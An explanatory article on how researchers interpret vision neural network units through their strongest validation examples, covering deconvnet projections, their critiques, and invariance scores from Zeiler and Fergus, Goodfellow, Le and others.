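# Understanding neural networks through selected examples: how validation images and texts reveal what a network responds to and what it ignores

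## What a network's response to examples can show

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training, not a programmer, sets the rules inside those layers by adjusting millions of numerical weights a little at a time. The finished network can label photographs very well while its builders have little idea what any one part of it computes. One way to find out is to run many examples through the network, record how strongly the part responds to each, and compare the examples that drive it strongly with those that barely move it. The results suggest that the part detects what the strong examples share and ignores what varies among them.

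In the 1950s, the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) draws a parallel between this experiment and the study of artificial networks. The method is much easier to use on artificial networks, because a program can read the value of every neuron for every image.

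### Units and their activations

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a review of networks for computer vision, give the formula as

$$h_j = F\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ij}$ the weights and $b_j$ the constant. The value $h_j$ that comes out for a given input is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of $F$ replaces every negative sum with zero, so that the neuron is either silent or active to some degree.

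Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, apply the same small set of weights (a filter) at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, in which a high value means that the filter's pattern occurs at the matching place in the picture. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a network with 256 feature maps in its fifth convolutional layer, each a grid of 13 by 13. To rank images by a feature map, a researcher needs one number per image and can use the largest value in the grid. The position of that value also shows which patch of the image to crop and inspect.

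Neurons can also act in combination. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and its activation on an input is the weighted sum of theirs. A single neuron is a direction with one weight at 1 and the rest at 0. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that single neurons are special in any other way. Using handwritten digits and photographs, they collected the images with the highest activation for single neurons and for randomly chosen directions. The images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as those for a single neuron.

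Another drawback of single neurons is that they are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate the concepts that real neurons combine. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Each SAE feature has a value for every input, just as a neuron does. The word "unit" covers neurons, feature maps and SAE features, and researchers can treat a direction as a unit too.

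### Real examples and synthetic ones

Yosinski and colleagues divided the methods for studying a single neuron into dataset-centric methods, which require a trained network and data to run through it, and network-centric methods, which require only the network. Hadji and Wildes adopted this division in their review.

The typical network-centric method builds an image from scratch. It starts from random noise and computes, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation. It shifts all the pixels slightly in the favourable direction and repeats this many times:

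$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation on image $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce high-frequency patterns that excite the unit but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add penalties that favour smooth or natural-looking images, but the resulting image then reflects the penalties as well as the unit.

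Real photographs are always legible, but a collection contains only what somebody happened to photograph. Nguyen and colleagues also note that running a large collection through the network takes a lot of computation, and that many strong examples are difficult to summarize in one description. Hadji and Wildes object that interpretation of both real and synthetic images is subjective and usually relies on visual inspection by the people who invented the method. Later experimenters responded by testing whether outsiders could predict a unit's response from either kind of image.

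### Top examples, and why researchers hold them out

The probe set $D$ is the collection of examples, and $a_u(x)$ is the activation of unit $u$ on example $x$. The unit's top-$k$ set is the $k$ examples in $D$ with the highest $a_u(x)$, and its bottom examples are those with the lowest. For a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero, the bottom examples are often uninformative because thousands of unrelated images may tie at zero. The useful low examples are those that resemble the top examples in some respect but do not activate the unit.

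The choice of $k$ varies. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) showed nine image patches per feature map, and nine became common. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a procedure for language models that stores the 1,000 highest activations of each feature and draws 15 of those inputs at random, which should give a more varied sample than the top 15. The size of the probe set also matters, because the top nine of a million images are more extreme than the top nine of ten thousand.

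Researchers usually prefer to probe a network with examples that played no part in training, and the validation set, labelled data kept aside to check the network, is the obvious source. A network can memorise individual training examples, so a training photograph may top a unit's list because the network stored that photograph, in which case it reveals little about any property it shares with others. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that memorised examples often depend on a small set of neurons, possibly spread over several layers. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to direct memorisation into designated neurons, then switched those neurons off. Accuracy on deliberately mislabelled digits, which a network can match to their false labels only by memorising them, fell from 100% to 0.1%. Ordinary training does not separate memorising neurons from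 the rest so neatly, but the result makes it plausible that a unit's activation can depend on the network having seen a particular picture before.

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained very small networks on datasets of different sizes. The networks stored the data points themselves when they had little data and general features when they had more. If larger networks behave similarly, the choice between training and held-out examples should matter little when training data are plentiful and the property in question appears in thousands of examples. Yosinski and colleagues showed the top nine images from the training set. Training sets also have the advantage of size. ImageNet's, the usual one for photographs, has 1.3 million images, so a search through it can turn up rarer things.

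Held-out examples can share biases with the training data, because a validation set normally comes from the same source as the training set. If dogs mostly stand on lawns in the training images, they will mostly stand on lawns in the validation images too. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) instead collected their training images separately from their test videos, and in different places.

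### Invariance

A unit is invariant to a change if its response to the changed input stays within a small margin of its response to the original. In symbols, for a set of inputs $S$, a set of changes $\Gamma$ and a margin $\varepsilon$,

$$|a_u(\tau(x)) - a_u(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and } \tau \in \Gamma.$$

A claim of invariance is hard to assess unless it states the inputs, the changes and the margin. A face detector may tolerate a tilt of ten degrees and fail on a face turned upside down, so whether it is "invariant to rotation" depends on $\Gamma$. Goodfellow and colleagues give rotations of less than 15 degrees as an example of a stated range.

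The choice of $S$ also needs care. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) points out that a neuron that is silent on both the original and the changed image passes the test trivially. A neuron that is always on also passes for every change. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore define an invariant neuron as one that keeps a high response to its feature under the changes, and they also require selectivity, which means the neuron must respond weakly when the feature is absent.

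The single strongest example cannot reveal an invariance, even in principle. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain why with two kinds of cell from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and angle in one exact position, while a complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever they fall. In a realistic model of the complex cell, the response varies slightly with position but stays above 80% of its maximum. The model therefore still has one best image, a patch of stripes just like the simple cell's. A researcher who looked only at the best image would conclude that the two cells do the same thing.

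To address this, they looked for a set of images that excite a unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. In one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, they could at least double the smallest difference between any two images in the set, and for some units multiply it by up to a hundred, while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. The images were synthetic, but the same reasoning applies to photographs. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) similarly searches hidden layers of another classifier for image changes that leave a unit's activation steady.

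Top examples from a probe set are weaker evidence of invariance than the definition requires. Invariance is defined by comparing an image with an altered copy of itself, whereas two photographs from a collection differ in hundreds of ways at once. Variation among the top examples suggests an invariance, but testing it still requires altering an image and comparing the network's responses.

### Eight invented photographs

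The following unit and its activations are an invention, small enough to check by eye.

| Photograph | Activation |
|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 9.1 |
| Second dog on grass | 9.0 |
| Cow on grass | 8.8 |
| Bare lawn | 8.7 |
| Football on grass | 8.5 |
| Green wall | 1.2 |
| Dog on beach | 0.6 |
| Dog on sofa | 0.4 |

With $k = 2$, the top examples are two dogs, and most people would label the unit "dog". With $k = 5$, they also include a cow, a football and an empty lawn, which activate the unit nearly as much, so "grass" is the better label.

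The three low photographs are as informative as the five high ones. Two of them contain dogs, so a dog alone is not enough to cause a strong response. The wall shows the same for green, and the beach shows it for being outdoors. The photograph of the dog on the beach is especially useful because it keeps the animal but changes the ground.

The top five also suggest that the response is largely invariant to what stands on the grass. This changes from picture to picture, but the activation stays between 8.5 and 9.1, a spread of about 7% of the maximum. The pictures with dogs score slightly higher than the bare lawn, so a dog may add a little to the response, but two photographs are too few to tell.

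Even the label "grass" goes beyond what the table supports. Nobody has tested the unit on artificial turf, which looks like grass but isn't a plant. If turf scored 9, "green, blade-like texture" would be a better description. An image of a brown lawn would test whether the green is necessary.

The first problem arises when properties occur together. If the probe set had contained only the two dogs on grass and the dull green wall, "dog" and "grass" would have fitted the responses equally well. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. From that picture alone, we can't tell whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Raising $k$ does not help if every bird in the collection sits on a branch. We also need pictures of a bare branch or a bird in flight. The same ambiguity arises with real units. Zeiler and Fergus found one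 that responded to the grass in the background, whatever was in front of it.

The turf is an example of another problem, which is that the probe set can lack relevant inputs. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of top images does not explain how a network behaves on the rest of its possible inputs. They made a classifier label photographs of various objects "ostrich" by altering the photographs too slightly for a person to notice. Ordinary image collections do not contain such altered photographs, but they can also lack more ordinary images that matter. Goodfellow and colleagues mention human brain cells that respond to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, and even to her written name, and add that a larger set of images might well show the cells responding to other things.

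The strongest examples can leave out things that produce weaker responses. The invented table jumps from 8.5 to 1.2, but its top five would be the same if a hundred photographs of hay bales scored 4. When Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at a room, a feature map whose nine strongest training images showed dog faces and no flowers also responded to the flowers on a blanket. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron that responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs, so explanations based only on its strongest examples miss the dogs. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) presents a model with a known bias that appears in examples with middling responses but not in the strongest ones.

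*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that work on matching neurons to labelled concepts considered only exceptionally high activations. This is partly justified because weaker responses are harder to interpret. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) compared automatic descriptions of neurons with images from different parts of the activation range. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts. Some of those images may reflect a second role of the neuron, while others are probably there because the probe set had too few better matches. If a collection of 50,000 photographs contains 50 of a given concept, the top 5% must include at least 2,450 photographs of something else.

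## The nine strongest patches: Zeiler and Fergus, 2013

Zeiler and Fergus, both at New York University, set the pattern that later displays of top examples follow. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on ImageNet's training photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes, and then ran the 50,000 validation photographs through it. For each feature map, they found the nine highest activations and cropped the patch of the photograph that produced each one. They printed these patches beside nine computed pictures, meant to show what in each patch had activated the map. They chose which feature maps to show at random, which kept them from showing only the ones that made sense.

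In layer 2 the patches shared corners and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 had text and textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses. Zeiler and Fergus took the growing variety among a map's patches as a sign of growing invariance. Part of that growth may occur simply because a unit in layer 5 receives a much larger piece of the photograph than a unit in layer 2, so its patches have more room to differ.

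### Why nine patches instead of one

Earlier researchers had synthesised the single input that excites a unit most. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this gives no information about the unit's invariances. One proposed remedy was to measure how the response falls off around the best input $x^*$. At a peak the slope is zero, so for a small change $d$ the response is roughly

$$a(x^* + d) \approx a(x^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

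where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of the unit's second derivatives at $x^*$. If $d^{\top} H d$ is close to zero for some change, the unit barely reacts to that change, which makes it an invariance.

The trouble is that the formula holds only near $x^*$. A dog's head in profile differs from the same head seen from the front in most of its pixels, so a curve fitted tightly around the frontal view is no guide to the profile. Zeiler and Fergus argued that invariances in the higher layers are too complex for a quadratic to capture. They offered their display as a "non-parametric view of invariance", meaning that it assumes no formula for the shape of the response and simply shows which patterns activate the map. (They speak there of patterns from the training set, but the patches they printed come from the validation set.)

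The nine patches can differ from one another as much as the image collection allows, which is their main advantage over the quadratic approximation. But unlike the approximation, they don't provide a number for each direction of change. Measuring an invariance in the higher layers requires controlled image sets.

The strongest example is also unstable. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the strongest training image for individual feature maps at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The picture for a map sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph now activated it most strongly. With $k = 1$, a small change in the weights can therefore change what a unit appears to detect.

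### What 0.018% of the images can show

Nine images are only 0.018% of 50,000, but they are enough to establish that a map's strongest responses have something in common. If one validation photograph in ten contained a dog, nine photographs picked at random would all contain dogs about once in a billion tries. So if a map's top nine photographs all contain dogs, the map responds to dogs or to something that appears with them.

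Nine images are poor evidence that the map responds to nothing else. The validation set has 50 photographs per class on average, so a single class can fill all nine places. Suppose that a tenth of a map's strong responses come from a second kind of image, and that the nine patches are a random draw from the strong responses. The chance that none of the nine shows the second kind is $0.9^9$, or 39%. With 16 patches it drops to 19%, and with 50 to about 0.5%. By the same calculation, nine patches that all show the same thing are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a second kind that makes up as much as 28% of the strong responses.

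Real top examples are worse than a random draw in this respect, because they leave out patches that excite the map slightly less. Zeiler and Fergus do not explain why they chose nine, though nine patches fill a three-by-three grid. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) shows ten patches per filter in a similar display.

### From an activation back to the pixels

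The computed pictures beside the patches come from a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers of the trained network in reverse. It reuses the trained filters and learns nothing itself. Some of the layers it reverses perform max pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

1. Run the photograph through the network. At every pooling stage, record which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
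2. In the layer under study, keep the one activation of interest and set all the others to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero, since the feature maps on the way up are never negative.
5. Apply the transposed filters. On the way up, a filter multiplies a block of values by its weights and adds the products. On the way down, each value lays a copy of the filter's weights, scaled by that value, over the block it came from, and overlapping copies add up.
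6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out step 3 where there was no pooling, until the result has the size of the photograph.

If a neighbourhood holds the values 1, 5, 0 and 2, pooling keeps the 5 and discards the rest. Unpooling can put a value back where the 5 was, but it cannot recover the 1 or the 2. The filtering step is also approximate because, as Hadji and Wildes point out, transposing a filter is not guaranteed to undo a convolution.

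The procedure is close to something more familiar. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman showed that unpooling and transposed filtering are exactly the steps a program takes to compute the gradient, which is how much the activation would change with each pixel. The two methods differ only in how they treat rectification. The gradient passes a signal down through a neuron if that neuron was active on the way up. The deconvnet ignores this and passes the signal if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg and colleagues later required both conditions and called the result guided backpropagation. Three invented neurons show the difference:

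| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the way up, before rectifying | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Signal arriving from above | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Gradient passes down | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Deconvnet passes down | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes down | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron B was inactive for this photograph, yet the deconvnet sends a signal of 6 through it. The resulting picture can therefore contain structure that contributed nothing to the unit's activation. Zeiler and Fergus mention in the version published in 2014 that they also tried the gradient's rule and got significantly less clear pictures. Clearer pictures are easier to read, but they aren't necessarily more accurate about what the unit responds to.

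The layer 5 feature map for grass best shows why the projection is useful. Its nine patches appear to have little in common, and a viewer who looked only at the foreground objects would probably have judged the map uninterpretable. The projections all omit those objects and keep the grass behind them. Once a viewer knows to look at the grass, the patches themselves support this reading, and the varied foregrounds are evidence that the map ignores the objects in them. Zeiler and Fergus report no experiment in which they covered the grass to see whether the activation fell, so "grass" remained a well-motivated guess.

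Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve the leading network of the day. In the pictures of its first two layers, they saw that the first-layer filters covered little mid-sized detail and that the second layer contained false patterns caused by sampling the image too coarsely. They shrank the first filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. The share of validation images whose true class was missing from the network's top five predictions fell from 18.1%, in their copy of the old design, to 16.5%. This is decent evidence that the pictures of low layers carry real information, but it has little bearing on layer 5, where the interpretations are more ambitious.

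### Three checks on a handful of images

Zeiler and Fergus tested the projections by occlusion. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the total activity of the layer 5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph, along with the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the projection showed the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian" both dropped, and if the ball was still visible, the network classified the picture as "tennis ball".

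Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection corresponds to the structure that stimulates the map, and that this validates their other projections. But they tested only one map in each of three photographs, which is little evidence for such a broad conclusion. A drop in activity also doesn't show which feature under the square mattered, since a square over a dog's face hides fur, eyes, nose and outline together.

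In the other two photographs, the strongest map responded to something other than what the classifier relied on most. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's answer depended most on a wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest map responded to human faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many maps at once. Correctly identifying what the strongest map detects would therefore not have explained the network's answer in either case.

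Zeiler and Fergus then tested the network for invariance. They shifted five photographs vertically, rescaled them and rotated them by varying amounts, and measured how far the activations of a whole layer moved from their original values. Small changes had a large effect in layer 1 and a much smaller one in layer 7, near the output. The network's output was stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry, such as an entertainment centre.

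This is the right kind of experiment for testing invariance, but it measures whole layers, not individual units. A layer's total can stay fairly steady while some of its units change a great deal, so the result does not confirm that any particular unit is invariant in the way its nine patches suggest. The experiment also used only five photographs, so the one showing a symmetrical piece of furniture can have a large effect on the results.

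The third check asked whether the network treats the same part of different dogs in the same way. Zeiler and Fergus took five pictures of dogs facing the camera and masked the left eye in all of them, then the right eye, then the nose, and finally random regions. For dog $i$, let $\epsilon_i^l$ be the activations of layer $l$ for the original picture minus those for the masked one. They compared only the signs, that is, whether masking raised or lowered each activation:

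$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\, \mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$, the Hamming distance, counts the entries at which two lists disagree. A low score means that masking the part had a consistent effect from dog to dog. The mean scores were:

| Masked region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
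| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes and nose score lower than random regions, and Zeiler and Fergus therefore claim "some degree of correspondence" between parts. In layer 7, the scores are nearly equal, which they tentatively attribute to the upper layers distinguishing between breeds.

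Each of the five dogs appears in four of the ten pairs, so the scores rest on less independent evidence than ten pairs would suggest. The ranges for the nose and for random regions also overlap. Position may explain some of the eyes' advantage. All the dogs face the camera, so their left eyes are probably in similar positions in the pictures, and layer 5 still encodes position. If the random masks fell in different places from one dog to the next, the eyes could have scored better because of their position alone. Layer 7 has no grid of positions, and the advantage almost vanishes there, as this explanation would predict. Masking a fixed spot on dogs in varied poses would have helped to separate the two explanations. The visualization section of the 2014 version keeps the occlusion check but omits the transformed photographs and the dog parts.

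### The R-CNN display: one unit as an object detector

At about the same time, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) presented a display that used no projection. The paper's system, R-CNN, finds objects by proposing about 2,000 rectangular regions in a picture, stretching each to a fixed square and classifying it with the help of a convolutional network. To see what that network had learned, Girshick and colleagues picked one unit and used it as if it were an object detector.

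Girshick and colleagues computed the unit's activation on about 10 million held-out regions and sorted the regions from highest to lowest. At 2,000 regions per picture, these came from only about 5,000 pictures, and a high-scoring region has many near-copies shifted by a few pixels. The top 16 could therefore all show the same dog's face. To prevent this, they applied non-maximum suppression, a standard step in object detection that keeps the highest-scoring region, discards every region that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the regions that are left. They then displayed the top 16.

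The units came from the last pooling layer, which has $6 \times 6 \times 256 = 9{,}216$ of them. The 36 units that share a filter compute the same function at different positions, so only 256 are functionally distinct. Each unit can receive input from a 195 by 195 pixel square of the 227 by 227 pixel image, about three quarters of its area. Girshick and colleagues chose six of the 256 for the main display as a representative sample, which is a weaker safeguard against biased selection than the random draw that Zeiler and Fergus used. The six included units for people, text, red blobs and the glint of light on shiny surfaces.

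Girshick and colleagues wanted to see the different kinds of input that excite a unit, and so learn about its invariances, so they showed its top regions separately instead of averaging them. For one of the six units, the top regions contain both dog faces and arrays of dots. An average would have been a grey blur, and a single best example would have shown only one of the two. Even with 16 regions, it isn't clear whether the unit responds to two unrelated things or to dark spots on a lighter ground, such as a dog's eyes and nose. Sorting top images into groups makes such mixtures easier to spot, and later researchers automated the sorting.

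Sixteen regions out of 10 million is 0.00016%, a fraction about a hundred times smaller than Zeiler and Fergus's, so these regions are even less typical of the unit's usual activity.

Zeiler and Fergus knew of this work and thought their display went further because it shows not only the patch but also the structures inside it that excite the map. The main dispute became whether it does show those structures.

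### Replacing the response with noise

The most damaging experiment is in Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). If a projection portrays a particular neuron, it should change when the reverse pass starts from a different neuron. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, a standard image classifier, and kept the switches from that run. They then started the reverse pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The three pictures barely differed, particularly in the deeper layers.

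The switches largely explain this. They record where in the photograph each strong response occurred, so they already contain much of its layout, and any signal sent back down through the network goes to those same positions. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Scrambling the strengths of the waves but keeping their positions leaves the outlines of the image recognisable.

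Other results are consistent with this. Springenberg and colleagues found that without switches the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) proves that in a three-layer network with random weights, many filters and no max pooling, the deconvnet's output approaches random noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi used projections from AlexNet's final layer to outline the main object in 4,276 photographs. The deconvnet's outlines overlapped the true ones by 48%, compared with 46% for a fixed blob that did not depend on the photograph and 57% for the plain gradient.

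However, Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain the network that Zeiler and Fergus had used, and their own deconvnet pictures looked less sharp than the originals, so the original projections may have been somewhat more specific to each unit. The occlusion check does not show that they were. A unit in layer 5 receives input from a limited part of the photograph, and its projection must fall within that part whatever the unit detects. Covering that part will lower the activation even if the details of the projection are worthless.

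The ranking of the patches uses only the forward pass, in which the network computes its activations. It involves no switches or reversed layers, so replacing the strong response with noise before projecting would leave the same nine patches in the same order. Mahendran and Vedaldi themselves say that the selected image already represents the neuron before any projection. The experiment also does not affect the R-CNN display, which consists only of ranked regions. Hadji and Wildes therefore go too far when they conclude from the experiment that dataset-centric visualizations in general do not necessarily reveal what a feature map captures.

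This defence is less helpful for the grass map. The nine patches are still valid evidence, but the idea that the map responds to grass came from the projections, which are now in doubt. To test this idea without the projections, one could cover the grass in each of the nine patches, then cover the foreground object instead, and see which of the two lowers the activation. This would take eighteen forward passes.

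## Scoring invariance with controlled image sets

Covering the grass in a photograph tests what a unit detects. Researchers can also test what it ignores by changing something that should not matter, such as the angle of the picture. In 2009, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a score for this invariance in a single unit. It compares how often the unit fires on altered versions of the inputs that excite it most with how often it fires on inputs in general.

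### From activations to a score

An activation is a continuous number, so counting requires a threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues gave each unit $i$ its own threshold $t_i$ and recorded whether the unit fires on input $x$ as

$$f_i(x) = \mathbf{1}\{s_i h_i(x) > t_i\}$$

which equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation, and $s_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The sign is there because many units in their networks could signal a feature with a very negative value as easily as with a very positive one.

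The global firing rate is the share of random inputs on which the unit fires:

$$G(i) = \mathbb{E}[f_i(x)], \quad x \text{ drawn from } P(x)$$

The researchers set each threshold so that $G(i) = 0.01$. With 10,000 random images, the threshold falls just below the unit's hundredth highest activation.

They then took a set $Z$ of inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible. For each input $z$ they made a set $T(z)$ of altered versions, for example all rotations of less than 15 degrees. The local firing rate is the share of these versions on which the unit fires, and the invariance score is the ratio of the two rates:

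$$L(i) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\frac{1}{|T(z)|}\sum_{x \in T(z)} f_i(x), \qquad S(i) = \frac{L(i)}{G(i)}$$

Suppose an invented unit fires on 100 of 10,000 random images, so its global rate is 0.01. A researcher takes its 20 strongest images and makes 25 versions of each, at different small angles including zero. The unit fires on 200 of these 500 versions, so its local rate is 0.40 and its score is 0.40 / 0.01 = 40. In other words, it is 40 times as likely to fire on a rotated version of one of its strongest images as on a random image. Three other invented units show how the ratio behaves:

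| Unit | Global rate | Local rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, fires at many angles | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Selective, fires only at the original angle | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Fires on half of all images | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Always fires | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The unit that always fires has a perfect local rate, so without the division it would count as the most invariant of the four. Dividing by the global rate gives it a score of 1, the same as a unit that fires at random.

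In practice, setting the threshold makes the division mostly unnecessary. If every unit fires on exactly 1% of random inputs, dividing by that rate multiplies every local rate by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The division matters for units that return the same value repeatedly, because for some of these no threshold gives a rate of 1%. For example, a unit stuck at one value fires either always or never.

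The 1% target also makes the score depend on the random inputs. If 5% of the images in a collection contain a face, a good face detector can fire on only the fifth of the faces it responds to most strongly, so a tilted face may miss the threshold despite a high response. If only 0.1% of the images contain a face, the threshold has to drop until the unit also fires on other things, and the response to the tilted face easily exceeds it. The same unit would get a higher score with the second collection.

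### Stripes and videos

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to two sets of controlled images. One consisted of computed stripes, with the brightness at point $(x, y)$ given by

$$I(x,y) = b + a\sin\big(\omega(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta - \phi)\big)$$

Changing $\phi$ shifts the stripes, and changing $\theta$ rotates them. The control is exact, but there is little else to vary.

The other set came from videos shot at 60 frames per second. When a patch of a frame excited a unit, the altered versions were the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later. This let the researchers test how units respond when an object turns in depth, without simulating the turn. However, five frames last only a twelfth of a second, so the changes were small.

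The striped images and the videos gave similar scores for shifts across 378 single-layer networks. The scores agreed less closely for rotation within the picture, partly because the researchers had rotated the camera by hand, which added other movements.

The clearest gains in invariance with depth came from a two-layer convolutional deep belief network. Network scores average only the top-scoring units in a layer, since a good network might use some units for position and others for orientation.

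| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, shifted | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Stripes, rotated | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Video, shifted | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Video, turned in depth | 10.7 | 19.3 |

At a global rate of 0.01, the maximum score is 100, so a score of 95.3 means the units fired on about 95% of the shifted stripes. The score of 19.3 means they fired on only about 19% of the frames around those that activated them most strongly. The thresholds for stripes and videos were set using different random inputs, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but it would clearly be unwise to infer tolerance of real movement from tolerance of moving stripes.

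This network tolerates small shifts by design. Stacked autoencoders, which lack this feature, improved only modestly with depth, and the deeper ones were slightly less invariant to shifts but more invariant to rotation. The right training penalties in a single layer made a larger difference than extra layers did. So depth alone does not guarantee the growing variety that Zeiler and Fergus saw in deeper layers.

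The score also doesn't show at which angles a unit fails to fire. A local rate of 0.40 could come from a unit that always fires up to six degrees and never beyond, or from one that fires at scattered angles. A plot of the response against the angle would distinguish them.

### A face unit trained without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) drew plots of this kind for a single neuron. They trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, then looked for a neuron that responds to faces.

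Le and colleagues used a test set of 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest other objects. For every neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Calling every image a non-face would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. The 81.7% is probably slightly too high, because they picked the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to measure its accuracy.

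Le and colleagues also displayed the neuron's 48 strongest test images and took them as confirmation that it had learned the concept of a face. Those images are 0.13% of the test set, so they could not have shown that the neuron misclassifies about 6,800 of the 37,000 images. The researchers warned that the strongest images may reflect noise, and they synthesised an optimal image as a second check.

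The faces came from one photo collection and the other objects from another, so a difference in photographic style might have helped the neuron tell them apart. Style was probably not the main reason for the neuron's accuracy, though. When Le and colleagues removed the training frames in which a standard program detected a face and retrained the network, the best neuron's accuracy dropped to 72.5%.

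To test invariance, they shifted and rescaled ten face images, and also used ten sequences of heads turning away from the camera. They plotted the neuron's average response against the amount of change and concluded that it was robust to all three changes. This result is more informative than it would be for a convolutional network, because this network did not share weights between positions and had to learn more of its tolerance from the data. But ten faces is a small sample (Zeiler and Fergus's transformation test used five photographs), and the average can stay high even if the response to one or two faces collapses.

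Together, the two tests cover what the ratio of Goodfellow and colleagues combines. The 37,000 images test selectivity, and the altered faces test invariance.

### Searching for invariances that nobody has guessed

People thought of shifts, rescaling and rotation in advance. As Cadena and colleagues point out, a test of this type measures invariance to a known change but cannot discover an unknown one. Their own search for varied images that all excite one unit $u$ needs no list of changes. It adjusts a batch of synthetic images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to maximise

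$$\sum_{i} a_u(x_i) + \alpha\sum_{i}\log q(x_i) + \lambda\min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the unit's activation. The second uses $q(x_i)$, the probability of the image under a model of natural images, to steer the search away from meaningless patterns. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. The average distance would work less well, because a batch in two tight clusters can have a high average with only two different pictures. The researchers raised $\lambda$ as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

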